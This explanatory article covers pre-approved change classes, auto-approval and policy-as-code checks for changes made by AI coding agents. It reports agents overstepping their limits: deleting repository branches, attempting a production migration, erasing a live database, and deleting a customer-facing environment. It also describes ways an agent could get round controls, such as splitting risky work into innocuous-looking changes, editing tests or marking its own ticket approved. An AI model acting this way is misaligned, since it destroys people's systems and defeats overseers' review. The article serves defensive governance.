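# Pre-approved change classes and risk-based auto-approval for changes made by AI agents

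## What a change approval is and what AI agents alter

A change approval is a decision, by someone with the authority to make it, that a proposed change to software or a running computer system may go ahead. Organisations that run IT services require approval because a bad change can take a service down or expose its data. They have long given advance approval to whole classes of routine, low-risk changes that follow a known procedure. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that edits files and runs commands on its own to finish a task. At some companies, agents now help produce changes faster than people can review them. Some of those companies have responded by widening the pre-approved classes and letting software give approvals that a person used to give. An agent-made change is any change to code, configuration or a running system that an agent wrote or carried out, no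 matter who asked for it.

### The types of change and who authorises them

Most of the vocabulary comes from ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on managing IT services. ITIL 4 defines a change as adding, altering or removing anything that could affect a service, even indirectly; AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4* reproduces the definition from the official guide. This includes a new line of code, a firewall setting or a deleted database table, whether a person, a script or an agent did the work. ITIL Version 5 came out in January 2026, but its glossary, which ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained* reprints, keeps the same aims of assessing risk, authorising changes and managing their schedule. The detailed guides were due only in the second half of the year, so ITIL 4's three types of change remain the usual starting point.

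A standard change is low-risk, common and documented step by step, such as issuing a new employee the company's usual laptop. Nobody reassesses the risk each time because, as Atlassian's *Types of change management for ITSM teams* explains, the process has already been assessed and approved. A normal change needs its own assessment and authorisation before it happens. Upgrading the database behind a payroll system would usually be a normal change. An emergency change, such as patching a security hole that attackers are already using, has to happen as soon as possible.

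In ServiceNow, a widely used program for handling change requests, a standard change skips approval by both colleagues and the central board, according to ServiceNow's *Change types*. A normal change needs two levels of approval. An emergency change skips the colleagues and goes straight to the board's approval group, so it still needs approval beforehand but gets it faster. People in a hurry therefore have a reason to call their change an emergency, and organisations guard against that. The US Internal Revenue Service's *2.125.1 Change Management Policy* (2026) restricts the label to serious incidents and imminent disruption, and requires a review afterwards. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, the university's guide for its IT staff, lists a high share of emergency changes as one sign that the practice is working badly.

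The change authority is the person or group entitled to authorise a given type of change. Metro State assigns this role according to the type of change and its potential impact. A change advisory board is a committee that gives expert advice on proposed changes, typically the larger ones. Formally, the board advises the authority, which makes the decision, and the IRS defines its own board as a body that reviews and recommends. In practice the two roles can overlap, as in the ServiceNow process just described, where the board's group authorises changes.

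The change authority also does not have to be a person. ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4* calls it a common misconception that the previous version of ITIL required every change to go before the board. It lists peer review and automated approval in a software pipeline among the forms a change authority can take under ITIL 4. On that reading, approval by software was already acceptable in principle before the question of extending it to agents arose. It is harder to decide which changes software may approve and on what evidence.

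Segregation of duties, as auditors call it, is another older rule that bears on AI agents. The IRS forbids any individual to control a change from end to end, and the person who authorises it must be independent of the person who carries it out. This protects against honest mistakes as well as fraud, because a second person has to look at the change.

### From pull request to production

To change the code of a live system, a developer first edits a separate copy of the codebase, called a branch. The developer then opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits that others can examine before it is merged into the shared code. Meta's engineers call a pull request a "diff" and merging it "landing."

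Automated checks build the software with the new edits and run its tests, either before the other steps or alongside them. According to *About protected branches*, from the code-hosting service GitHub, administrators can block merges into the main branch until the required checks pass and the pull request has a set number of approving reviews. They can also require one of those reviews to come from a code owner, meaning the person or team responsible for the affected files. Another optional setting cancels existing approvals when someone pushes new edits. GitHub recommends it to anyone worried that an author could get approval for harmless code and then add something else.

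Somebody then merges the pull request, which puts the edits into the shared codebase. The edits reach users only at deployment, when the organisation installs the new version on its production systems, and this step can require another approval. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a team can name up to six people or groups as required reviewers for a release. Any one of them can approve it, and the team can bar whoever started the release from doing so. Large companies often then release in stages. At Meta, a change goes to a small part of the system first and spreads from there, while engineers watch the logs, ready to roll it back.

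Traditionally, a person has had to approve a change twice, once when reviewing the pull request and again when releasing it to production. Not every team requires both approvals, and GitHub lets administrators bypass them by default. Software could give the second approval early on. For example, a tool such as ServiceNow can send GitHub an automated approval for a deployment. Most of the recent argument is about the first approval, the review of the code itself.

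### Auto-approval and auto-merge

Two features with similar names do quite different things at that point. Auto-merge puts an approved change into the codebase without a person pressing the button. GitHub made it generally available in February 2021, as GitHub's *Pull request auto-merge is now generally available* (2021) records, and the aim was modest: developers no longer had to wait for slow tests to finish just to click "merge". It supplies no approval. If the rules demand one review and nobody has given it, the pull request sits there indefinitely. (If the rules demand no review at all, auto-merge will merge anything that passes the tests, but then the team had already decided to do without a reviewer.)

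Auto-approval is the bigger step because software gives the approval that a person would otherwise have to give. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, had already been commenting on pull requests. On 1 September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval could count toward the number a repository requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. When it is off, Copilot still assesses whether a pull request is ready, but the assessment doesn't affect whether the pull request can be merged.

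Combining the two lets a change go from proposal to merged code with no person involved. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells this combination. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) describes agents with separate jobs. One reviews pull requests, another repairs failing tests and merge conflicts but cannot approve anything, and a third approves routine changes under a policy that the team writes in plain language and keeps in the repository. GitHub's auto-merge still does the merging. Open-source projects have begun to do something similar. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a machine-learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from its own maintainers.

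When organisations wrote their earlier rules, "one approval required" meant approval by one person. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* warns in its governance advice that GitHub can count a bot's approving review toward the required total, so a change can now meet the rule without human review. An auditor who finds the rule still in place could easily assume that a human looked at every change. Segregation of duties is also harder to establish. If one Claude agent writes the code and another approves it, the agents are separate, but it is doubtful at best that they are independent in the sense the IRS intends.

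### Volume, variation and direct commands

Agents most obviously alter how much there is to approve. The best-known figures come from Meta, where Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, reported that over one year significant lines of code per human-landed diff rose by 105.9% and diffs per developer per month rose by 51%. They attribute over 80% of the growth to agentic AI, though it is unclear from their wording whether that share covers both increases or only the second. If both increases applied to the same set of diffs, each developer would be sending out roughly three times as much code as a year before (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1), but the two measures may not cover quite the same diffs.

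The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period, and in some large groups thousands of diffs were waiting for review. These numbers come from one very large company, in a paper that argues for a system the company built to relieve the backlog, so other firms may not see growth on the same scale. The trend is probably general, though. In a blog post quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, Anthropic reports something similar in its Claude Code team, whose merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026. It says approval by a person is "easy to keep up with when people write every line". Anthropic was launching a product at the time, and nobody outside the company has checked the figure. Still, it is hard to dispute that an organisation can double its agents' output much more quickly than it can double the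 hours its engineers spend reading.

Variation in agents' changes gets less attention than their volume but may matter more for pre-approval. A standard change can be pre-approved because its steps are the same each time and have worked before, so they will very likely work again. Suppose a company needs to replace an old function with a new one in ten thousand files. Reviewers can approve a script that makes exactly that substitution once, because they know what edit it will make, even if some file turns out to depend on the old function in an odd way. An agent with the same instruction writes each edit anew. It may tidy up nearby code in one file and handle an error differently in the next, and a second run may not match the first.

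Adams and colleagues report that under Meta's rules, the company can give blanket approval to a bulk edit that a fixed program fully specifies, but when a language model generates the edits, each diff has to pass its own checks. Both kinds of work carry the same label, such as "migrate to the new function", but the label doesn't guarantee the same thing about the contents of the edits.

The last alteration is that agents with command-line access can act on a live system directly, bypassing the pull request and its sequence of tests, review and merge. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such misbehaviour by its own models. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. In another, an agent attempted a migration, a change to the structure of the stored data, against a production database. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness, meaning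 the model took initiative that the user never intended. Both actions are changes by ITIL's definition, but neither produces a set of edits for a reviewer to read beforehand.

People can also type dangerous commands, and organizations have traditionally controlled this by requiring a change request. The IRS, for example, requires a formal record before anyone changes a system, except in an emergency. That process seems unlikely to work for an agent that issues dozens of commands in an afternoon. The usual substitute is a prompt asking the user to permit each command, which is a kind of approval. Anthropic now offers a mode in which classifiers, themselves AI models, handle those prompts instead of the user, so auto-approval now applies to direct commands as well as code.

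### Where opinion divides

There are three main positions on how to approve changes made by AI agents. The first is that a person should approve every change, however small it looks. The second is that an organisation should approve a class of change once, as with ITIL's standard changes, and let agents make changes in that class without further approval. The third is that software should score each change for risk as it arrives, approve those that score low enough and send the rest to a person.

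People who hold these positions disagree partly about facts and partly about control. They disagree about whether skipping human approval lets more faults through, given how quickly a tired reviewer can approve changes, and whether anyone can judge a change's blast radius (how many services and users, and how much data, it would harm if it went wrong) before it runs. It is also not obvious who should define the classes and keep them up to date. An agent might also, intentionally or not, get round any classification by splitting one risky piece of work into several changes that each look harmless.

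## The case for a person approving every agent-made change

Most people who hold this position would let an agent write a change, test it and collect the evidence for it, but want a person to decide whether it goes ahead. iDalko, which sells release-management apps for the work-tracking program Jira, argues in *Humans approve. Agents investigate* that approval "has to stay human, auditable, and accountable". It would let an agent trace a change from the original request through the code and tests to the security scan and flag anything that looks odd, but doesn't want the agent to recommend a decision.

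iDalko has something to gain here, since its customers are the people who run approvals. It also limits the claim to the present. It would not give an agent control of a production deployment today, but it expects agents to earn that control in stages, sooner than most people think.

### Somebody has to answer for the change

When a change wipes out customers' data, the organisation needs someone who could have stopped it and can explain why it went ahead. Nobody can dismiss or sue a model. An engineer whose name goes on the approval has a reason to check the change before signing.

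GitHub has built part of this into its Copilot cloud agent, which writes code and opens pull requests. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of who is responsible at each step of such work, the agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and the user who asked for the work cannot approve it either. Each commit (a saved set of edits) names the agent as author and that user as co-author, and links to the session log. An investigator can therefore trace a faulty line of code to the user who requested the work.

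Accountability doesn't quite require a person to approve each change. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) separates endorsement, which is accepting a particular pull request, from accountability, which is responsibility for the code once it is merged. A team can be accountable for code that nobody endorsed, because it was merged under the team's own rules. Probably the best reply from those who want a person to approve every change is that nobody has a reason to read a new change if responsibility rests on a whole team, or on whoever wrote the rule last year.

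The person accountable for a change is often the one who started the agent. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that 77.51% of merged agent pull requests were merged by their contributor, compared with 57.63% of merged human ones. Some of these self-merges may come from projects with only one active developer. Still, a record of who merged a change is weak evidence that a second person reviewed it.

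### Two models may miss the same thing

If one model writes the code and another reviews it, a fault gets through only when both miss it. Suppose each model misses 10% of faults of a given kind. If their misses are independent, 1% of those faults get through (0.1 × 0.1). If both models miss exactly the same faults, 10% get through, as many as without the second model.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family sit close to the bad end of that range because they share an architecture, training data and a reward signal. It calls them "two samples from the same prior", meaning two draws from one set of learned expectations. It also argues that a reviewing model with no separate specification can only check the code against itself. Code can be consistent and still do something the company never wanted, and the person who requested the change is better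 placed to notice that.

There is decent evidence that different models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the correlation substantially higher among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard in that analysis, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, random picks among the three wrong ones would match about 33% of the time.

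Those were mostly multiple-choice questions, and reviewing code is a different job. *When Does a Second Model Help?* also measured code reviewers directly, dividing the number of defects that both of two reviews found by the number that at least one found. For two reviews by the same model, this overlap was 52.2%. So a second review by the same model still found many defects that the first had missed, though the figure doesn't include defects that both missed.

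A company can weaken the argument for human approval by having a model from a different developer review the changes, but it probably can't remove the argument, because accurate models tend to make the same errors regardless of who built them. Model reviewers can also overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements, according to earlier work surveyed in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026).

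A human reviewer who reads only the agent's summary of its own work isn't independent, because they inherit the agent's mistakes. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports a near miss described by David Loker, a vice-president at CodeRabbit, which makes a code-review tool. An AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's system. The code might have passed a quick review, and it would have brought down the production database. The argument therefore supports review by someone who knows the system and has time to think about the change, which takes more time and expertise than simply having a person approve it.

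### A wrong assumption at full speed

The incident in Nolan's headline happened to Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It erased the live system's network, services and database, which held years of course data. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, helped him recover the data. He wrote that he had relied on the agent too much, and that letting it both make and execute the changes had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

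People make this mistake too, but a person usually works through a deletion more slowly and has more chances to notice that something looks wrong. iDalko gives the same reason for keeping agents away from production, citing the harm automation can do when it "acts on a wrong assumption at full speed". Approval adds a pause before a wrong assumption can cause damage. Claude Code can be set to ask first, but some programmers let it decide more on its own to save time.

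### What happened at Amazon

The best-known incidents are Amazon's, and they are less clear-cut than the headlines suggest. They begin with Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 and urged its staff to use. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions a target of 80% weekly use.

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, make changes in mid-December. According to The Decoder's account of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment, and a customer-facing system was disrupted for 13 hours. AWS had given Kiro the same permissions as its operator, and the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that AWS normally required.

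Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the disruption. It said it had since made peer review mandatory for production access. The newspaper had also reported a second outage, involving an assistant called Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that the second outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

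Amazon's retail website then started failing. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites the Financial Times's count of four high-severity incidents in one week of March, including a six-hour failure on 5 March that kept shoppers from checking out. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, puts the losses at 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March.

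Amazon's retail technology teams discussed the outages at a meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for the meeting that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). The newspaper also reported a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon already had ordinary code review, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, so a separate requirement for AI output would have been new. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that somebody had deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting.

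Amazon denied most of this. It told Fortune that only one of the incidents was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that junior and mid-level engineers did not need such sign-off. It said in a public correction that an engineer in the AI-related incident had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the meeting as routine, but Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* says that attendance, normally optional, was mandatory that week.

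The two accounts can be partly reconciled. Business Insider's documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems, under which two people must review each change. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and Amazon's denial. The reset and the denial are consistent if the reset covers every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it.

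Amazon and the Financial Times contradict each other on the sign-off rule. A manager may have proposed a rule that the company never adopted, but nobody has established that. Outsiders also can't tell whether AI contributed to one incident or several.

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree mainly over whether the AI tool or the permissions caused the December interruption. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved but calls that a coincidence, and the Financial Times included Amazon's explanation about permissions in its original story. They may also disagree over the length of the interruption, which Amazon calls brief, though its statement gives no duration. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of "blaming the humans for not supervising the AI properly". The charge is awkward for the accountability argument, because a named approver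 can easily end up as merely the person to blame.

The December deletion still supports this position, since a second person might well have stopped it, and Amazon responded by requiring one. The March evidence is weaker. According to the internal documents, the change behind the 5 March outage went out without the formal documentation and approval process. That is a good reason to enforce approval, but the outage has no established connection with agents. The wiki incident even counts against the position, because there was already a person between the AI tool and the system, and that person acted on the tool's bad advice.

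None of the reported measures required a person to approve every agent-made change. The reset covered only critical systems, and the disputed sign-off rule covered only less experienced engineers. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the sign-off rule as fact and draws lessons from the outages, but it recommends senior review only for changes that affect things like revenue or compliance.

### When software approves and a person merges

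In an intermediate arrangement, software reviews and approves the pull request, but a person merges it. A named person can still refuse the change and is spared most of the reading. This does much less to catch blind spots shared by the agent that wrote the code and the model that reviewed it, because that model may be the only reviewer that read the code.

An approver with a few minutes can check that the description matches the request, that the edits touch only the expected files, and that the tests ran on the final version. They may also have information that the reviewing model lacks, such as that another team is halfway through a migration. To judge the logic of the code, they would have to do the review that the software was supposed to do for them.

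A pull request's visible features won't help a reviewer much in judging whether it will need a fix later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that their odds of receiving a later fix were 1.62 times those of human ones in the same repositories. At the time of merging, those that later needed a fix looked nearly the same as the rest. The clearest warning was the number of commits, so a person merging has some reason to be suspicious of a pull request that took many. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) notes that reviewers rarely know how each line was produced and rely on cues such as the description, the tests and the commit history, all of which an agent can supply.

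A favourable report from the software may also make the person less careful. iDalko warns that a team that sees a green report will quietly drop its own cross-checks, letting through a kind of failure the agent never learned to look for. The merge can become a formality, too. *Where Accountability Lives* found that GitHub's Copilot app offers an option called "agent merge", which apparently has the agent merge on the user's instruction once the repository's rules allow it.

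### The objection that people stop reading

The main objection, which also applies to the full position, is that people who have to approve all changes stop reading them and sign off with very little scrutiny. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that colleagues rely on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

iDalko half concedes this. It describes a change advisory board with thirty minutes to consider a release. The tests have passed, so the board approves on trust. Three weeks earlier another team had changed a service that the release depends on, but the test environment still pointed at the old version, and the release breaks within the hour. The example is a composite, and nothing in it involves an agent. More agent-made changes would leave such a board with less time for each one.

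Senior engineers are the obvious people to do the extra reviewing, but they are already short of time. In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, cited by Nolan, nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17% of juniors. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* notes that the reported sign-off rule would have added work at Amazon, which had laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025. Amazon disputes that the cuts led to more incidents.

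Supporters of per-change approval reply that the volume of changes is a choice. Willison, in *Anti-patterns*, part of a guide to programming with agents, tells developers never to open a pull request with code they haven't reviewed themselves, since that hands the real work to somebody else. He wants each pull request to be small enough to review efficiently and to include some evidence of effort, such as notes on manual testing or a video of the feature working. He also wants submitters to check the agent's description of the change, because agents write convincing descriptions. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* likewise advises giving agents smaller tasks. It found that each extra reviewer comment slightly raised the odds of merging a human's pull request and slightly lowered the odds for an agent's, perhaps because long discussions of agents' work mostly concern corrections.

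Splitting one large change into five small ones makes each easier to follow, but the total amount of code stays about the same. Having the submitter read the code first catches mistakes early, but the submitter isn't independent, so a second person still has to read it. Reviewers' load really falls only when they receive fewer changes, and then the company gives up part of the speed it brought in agents for.

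Companies have often rewarded engineers for sending more changes, which gives those engineers little reason to send fewer. A memo to Amazon's engineers, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), admits that the company has sometimes measured AI use by counting things like code changes and reviews. The memo calls such metrics deeply flawed but adds that they have so far correlated well with the results that matter.

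## The case for approving a class of change once

Approving a class of change once can also reduce reviewers' load, even as the number of changes keeps rising, because one decision covers many changes. A person still decides, but they approve a procedure rather than each change, and everyone who later runs the procedure relies on that approval.

### One judgement for many runs

Under Virginia Tech's *Operational Change Management Standard* (June 2026), approving the documented procedure for a "routine change" (ITIL's "standard change") "serves to authorize the application of the procedure as needed", so the staff who run it later need no new risk assessment or approval. The approval covers only the people or roles it designates, and only the procedure's documented purpose.

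An organisation can assess a class of change much more thoroughly than it could assess each change in the class. If a team spends four hours assessing a procedure that staff then run 400 times, the assessment takes 36 seconds per run, and nobody could assess a change properly in that time. But the danger grows in the same proportion, because a flaw that the assessors miss can recur in all 400 runs.

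One judgement can cover 400 runs only if the runs are alike. Virginia Tech requires a procedure that varies little between uses "apart from changes in parameters" (values the user fills in, such as a server name). The procedure must also have minimal visible effect on users and a risk rating of low or moderate. Staff rate the risk by answering six questions, including how many users the change affects and whether it can be tested and reversed. The worst answer sets the rating, so a procedure that is trivial to reverse is still high-risk if it would affect users across the campus.

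### The life of a class

A class usually begins as a change that people have already made under full approval. EGI, a European federation of research-computing providers, requires every candidate to go through as a normal change first. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Change Management FAQ*, staff can propose a standard change once the three most recent attempts have all succeeded. Mojaloop, an open-source payments project, also sets the minimum at three in its *Change management* document.

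Three successful runs are weak evidence that a procedure is reliable. A procedure that fails one time in five would succeed three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), but twenty times in a row only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). *Standard Change Candidates*, a documentation page from the software vendor Rezolve.ai, suggests a threshold of at least 20 runs, with no rollbacks and no serious linked incidents in the past 12 months. The vendor's software finds changes that fit this pattern in the change history and writes a description of them, and a change manager accepts or rejects the proposal.

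The vendor also suggests waiting until a pattern has gone six months without an incident. For agents, the waiting period may matter more than the number of runs. An agent could complete twenty runs in one quiet afternoon, which would show little about how the procedure behaves when the payroll system is busy at the end of the month.

Next, somebody writes down the steps and limits. Virginia Tech asks for the procedure's purpose, the people who may use it, the risk assessment, a record of testing and a dated approval. Stanford University's *Completing Standard Change Template Proposal* describes a template that only one named group can use. People using it can alter the change plan, but not the description or the risk assessment. An experienced engineer probably needs to alter the plan now and then, but an agent allowed to do the same could write a new plan every time, under a risk assessment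 made for the old one.

At Texas and Stanford, the change advisory board then approves the class. At Virginia Tech, the manager responsible for the system approves it and should also send moderate-risk procedures to the board. Later edits need approval too. According to ServiceNow's *Modify or retire a standard change template*, an approved edit creates a new version of the template, so an auditor should be able to work out which version was in force when a run went wrong.

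Once a class of change is approved, individual runs go ahead without a separate decision. Atlassian's *Create and update automation rules* describes a ready-made rule that approves a standard change, moves it straight to "Implementing" and posts a public comment to that effect.

Each run should still leave a record. Virginia Tech requires a separate one that identifies the procedure used. Texas exempts automated changes from its change-request process if they meet the criteria for a standard change. That saves paperwork when a fixed script makes the change, but it would suit agents badly, because people would need the record to find out later that an agent had departed from the procedure.

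The organisation also has to decide what counts as a failure. Texas counts any change that "significantly deviated from the implementation plan", whatever the outcome. A change would therefore count as a failure if the agent got the service working by improvising, which seems right if the approval was for the plan.

After a failure, the class should be suspended until somebody has reviewed it. VCU Technology Services' *Change Management System Process Guide*, last revised in 2016, comes closest to requiring this. Virginia Commonwealth University's change board and change manager review any failed pre-approved change and decide whether it stays on the approved list. Virginia Tech requires a review that should look for the root cause and recommend revisions to the procedure. Neither university automatically suspends the class while the review is pending. Withdrawing a class can also take time.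 Under ServiceNow's *Retire a change template*, a template stays available until the request to retire it is approved.

These delays are tolerable when people run a procedure once a week. VCU's board meets on Mondays and Thursdays, so an agent that ran a broken procedure every minute could repeat the failure more than 4,000 times between meetings. A class open to agents therefore needs an automatic stop, so that one failed run blocks all further runs until a person reinstates the class. An organisation could also start small. Atlassian's *Top 10 change management best practices* recommends automating three to five standard changes and monitoring them for a few months before adding more.

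### The IRS manual as a working example

The IRS rewrote its rules on changes in 2026, and they are stricter than the phrase "approved in advance" suggests. Its *Change Management Policy* (2026), in force since 5 June, defines a standard change as one that follows an approved "change model", a predefined way of handling a repeatable change. Its *Change Management Process* (2026), issued two weeks earlier, divides the life of a change into ten activities, from first coordination to closure.

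A standard change skips two of the most laborious activities, which are technical review and the design, building and testing of the change. It relies on authorisation that the authority gave in advance. For every request, a frontline manager still confirms that the business needs the change and that the request is complete, and a coordinator checks its classification. The manager's check isn't formally an authorisation, but a request can't move on without it. The policy also requires a documented assessment of each change's impact and a validated way to undo it, and it restricts all but emergency changes to approved deployment windows.

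Under the IRS process, an agent that proposed a standard change at two in the morning would wait for a manager, a coordinator and a deployment window. The process saves technical experts' time, but it doesn't let changes run unattended. If agents submitted hundreds of standard changes a day, the requests would pile up waiting for the manager. But the manager and the coordinator might notice that a request doesn't belong in its class, and Virginia Tech has nobody in that position by default.

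Advance approval also fits the IRS's rule on segregation of duties, because the people who approve a change model are independent of the agent that later uses it.

The IRS reviews failed changes to find the root cause and decide on corrective action. Neither document contains a rule that suspends the change model during that review.

### Humble's argument about software releases

Jez Humble, who managed a release tool at the software consultancy ThoughtWorks, thought organisations should use standard changes much more widely than they did. On a strict reading, a software release could never be a standard change, because every release contains different code. *Continuous Delivery and ITIL* (Humble, 2010) gets round this by focusing on how the code reaches its users. In the pipeline it describes, every release follows the same route, whatever code it contains. Each change goes into version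 control, passes automated tests in a production-like environment, and can then be deployed at the push of a button. The tool records what changed, who approved it and which tests ran.

He argued that operations staff put up barriers because a bad deployment is hard to repair. If teams had thorough automated tests and could quickly roll back or rebuild an environment, most of the need for those barriers would go away. Deployments would become less risky, so teams would deploy more often, with fewer changes in each deployment. Problems would then show up earlier, when they are easier to fix.

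Humble recommended treating all deployments as standard changes only in non-production environments, where a mistake doesn't reach customers. For other changes, he wanted faster approval. A board could agree beforehand which members needed to approve a given type of change, and those members could then approve it electronically in seconds. He said explicitly that he wasn't suggesting anyone bypass the board. His reasoning seems to extend to production systems that a team can test and restore equally well, but he didn't make that argument himself.

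For agents, the argument is that an organisation can approve the pipeline and stop worrying about who wrote the code. This depends heavily on the tests, and an agent that can edit the tests can make almost anything pass. Anthropic suggests a rule that stops its agent from editing test files while it is fixing a fault. The argument also assumes that releases get smaller as they get more frequent, but at Meta the average diff has grown longer. A rollback restores the old software, but it cannot unsend emails the new version sent or undo its exposure of customer data.

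### How policy as code enforces a class

If agents are to use a class without supervision, something has to check that each request belongs to it. Policy as code means writing the approval rules in a file that a machine evaluates against every change. Anthropic gives a full example for an insurer whose customer portal has separate environments for development, staging (where releases are rehearsed) and production.

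A short script runs before each release the agent attempts. It reads the software version, the change ticket number if there is one, and the name of the release tool, which identifies the environment. The script allows all releases to development. It allows a release to staging if it comes from the automated pipeline on the main branch, where somebody has already approved the merge, and otherwise asks the person running the session to confirm it. It allows a release to production only if the company's change system shows that the ticket is approved for exactly that version.

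The script refuses everything else, including any release tool that it has no rule for. The software also blocks the release if the script crashes or takes too long. The authority has judged only what the rules list, so letting unmatched requests through would approve changes that it never considered. If the insurer added a second production environment for a new country and nobody updated the file, the script would block the first release there and somebody would ask why, whereas a script that allowed unmatched requests could let agents release there for months before anyone noticed.

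Refused changes have to be referred to a person, or useful work stops. Anthropic's script gives the agent the reason for each refusal and the address for opening a change ticket, so that the agent can pass both on. In an unattended session, nobody can answer a script's request for confirmation, and the software treats the lack of an answer as a refusal.

The check is reliable only if the information it reads is accurate. Anthropic warns that the agent must not be able to write to the records the script consults, since it could then mark its own ticket "approved". The script also recognises production by the server's name, and whoever adds a server chooses its name, so a server called "deploy-dev" could lead to production. Anthropic advises having the production server check the ticket as well. The script should also sit in a folder that only administrators can write to, because an engineer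 with a copy in their own project could edit it to allow everything.

### A worked rule

Suppose an online shop runs several identical copies of its checkout service, which share the traffic between them. An agent watches the traffic and adjusts the number of copies. The team responsible for the platform approves this as a class and writes the following rule:

```
allow if
    action   = set number of copies
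    service  = checkout
    region   = eu-west
    copies   = a whole number from 3 to 10
    nothing else in the request changes
otherwise
    send to a person
```

The team set a minimum of three copies so that the shop could lose one and still have two. It set a maximum of ten because ten copies, at 20 connections each, use 200 of the 250 connections the database accepts.

On a busy morning the agent asks for seven copies in eu-west. The request meets every condition in the rule, so the platform makes the change and logs it without anyone examining the agent's reasons.

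During a sale, the agent asks for 14 copies in eu-west. They would need 280 connections, more than the database accepts, and some customers would start seeing errors. The rule doesn't cover connections, but its limit is 10 copies, so the request goes to a person, who might settle on 12 copies (240 connections) or enlarge the database first.

Later the agent asks for six copies in us-east. Six is within the range, but the team assessed only the eu-west database, and the one in us-east may be smaller. This request therefore also goes to a person, who may well approve it. If such requests keep coming, the team can assess us-east and widen the class.

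The condition that nothing else changes is easy to forget. Without it, an agent could get approval for a request that sets the number of copies to seven and also installs a different version of the software. The rule should also apply to the request the platform will carry out, rather than to the agent's description of it, which might leave something out.

### Ona's six criteria

Limits like these are harder to set for code edits, which have no obvious range of permitted values. Ona, which sells software for running coding agents, has tried to set them with a list of exclusions. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, explains that the company spent two weeks tracking pull requests to which the human reviewer had added only approval, then wrote a policy based on what those pull requests had in common.

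An AI agent reviews every pull request at Ona and approves those that meet all six criteria. If a pull request fails one, or the agent sees something else that deserves attention, a person has to review it. Engineers can't label their own work low-risk, and a person always merges the pull request. The table lists the criteria and, based on how most codebases are organised, how far a simple rule could check each.

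| Criterion | What a simple rule can check | What needs interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 lines changed, counting additions and deletions | The whole criterion | Nothing |
| No changes to protobuf, a format that defines the messages services exchange | File names ending in ".proto" | Very little |
| No database migrations | Files in the migrations folder | Code elsewhere that alters the structure of the data |
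| No changes to infrastructure or to the automated build and test configuration | File paths | Infrastructure settings kept in ordinary code |
| No changes to authentication or authorisation logic | Files that handle logins and permissions | Whether an edit elsewhere alters who can do what |
| No changes to audit logging or monitoring | Known logging and monitoring files | Whether an ordinary edit removes or alters a log entry |

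Authorisation is the hardest of these. An agent might speed up a slow invoice page by removing the condition in a database query that limited customers to their own invoices. The edit is one line long and touches no login-related files, so a rule based on file paths would let it through, and customers could then read each other's invoices. An AI reviewer is more likely to notice, but then the boundary of the class depends on how a model reads each change, and approving a class was meant to settle that boundary in advance.

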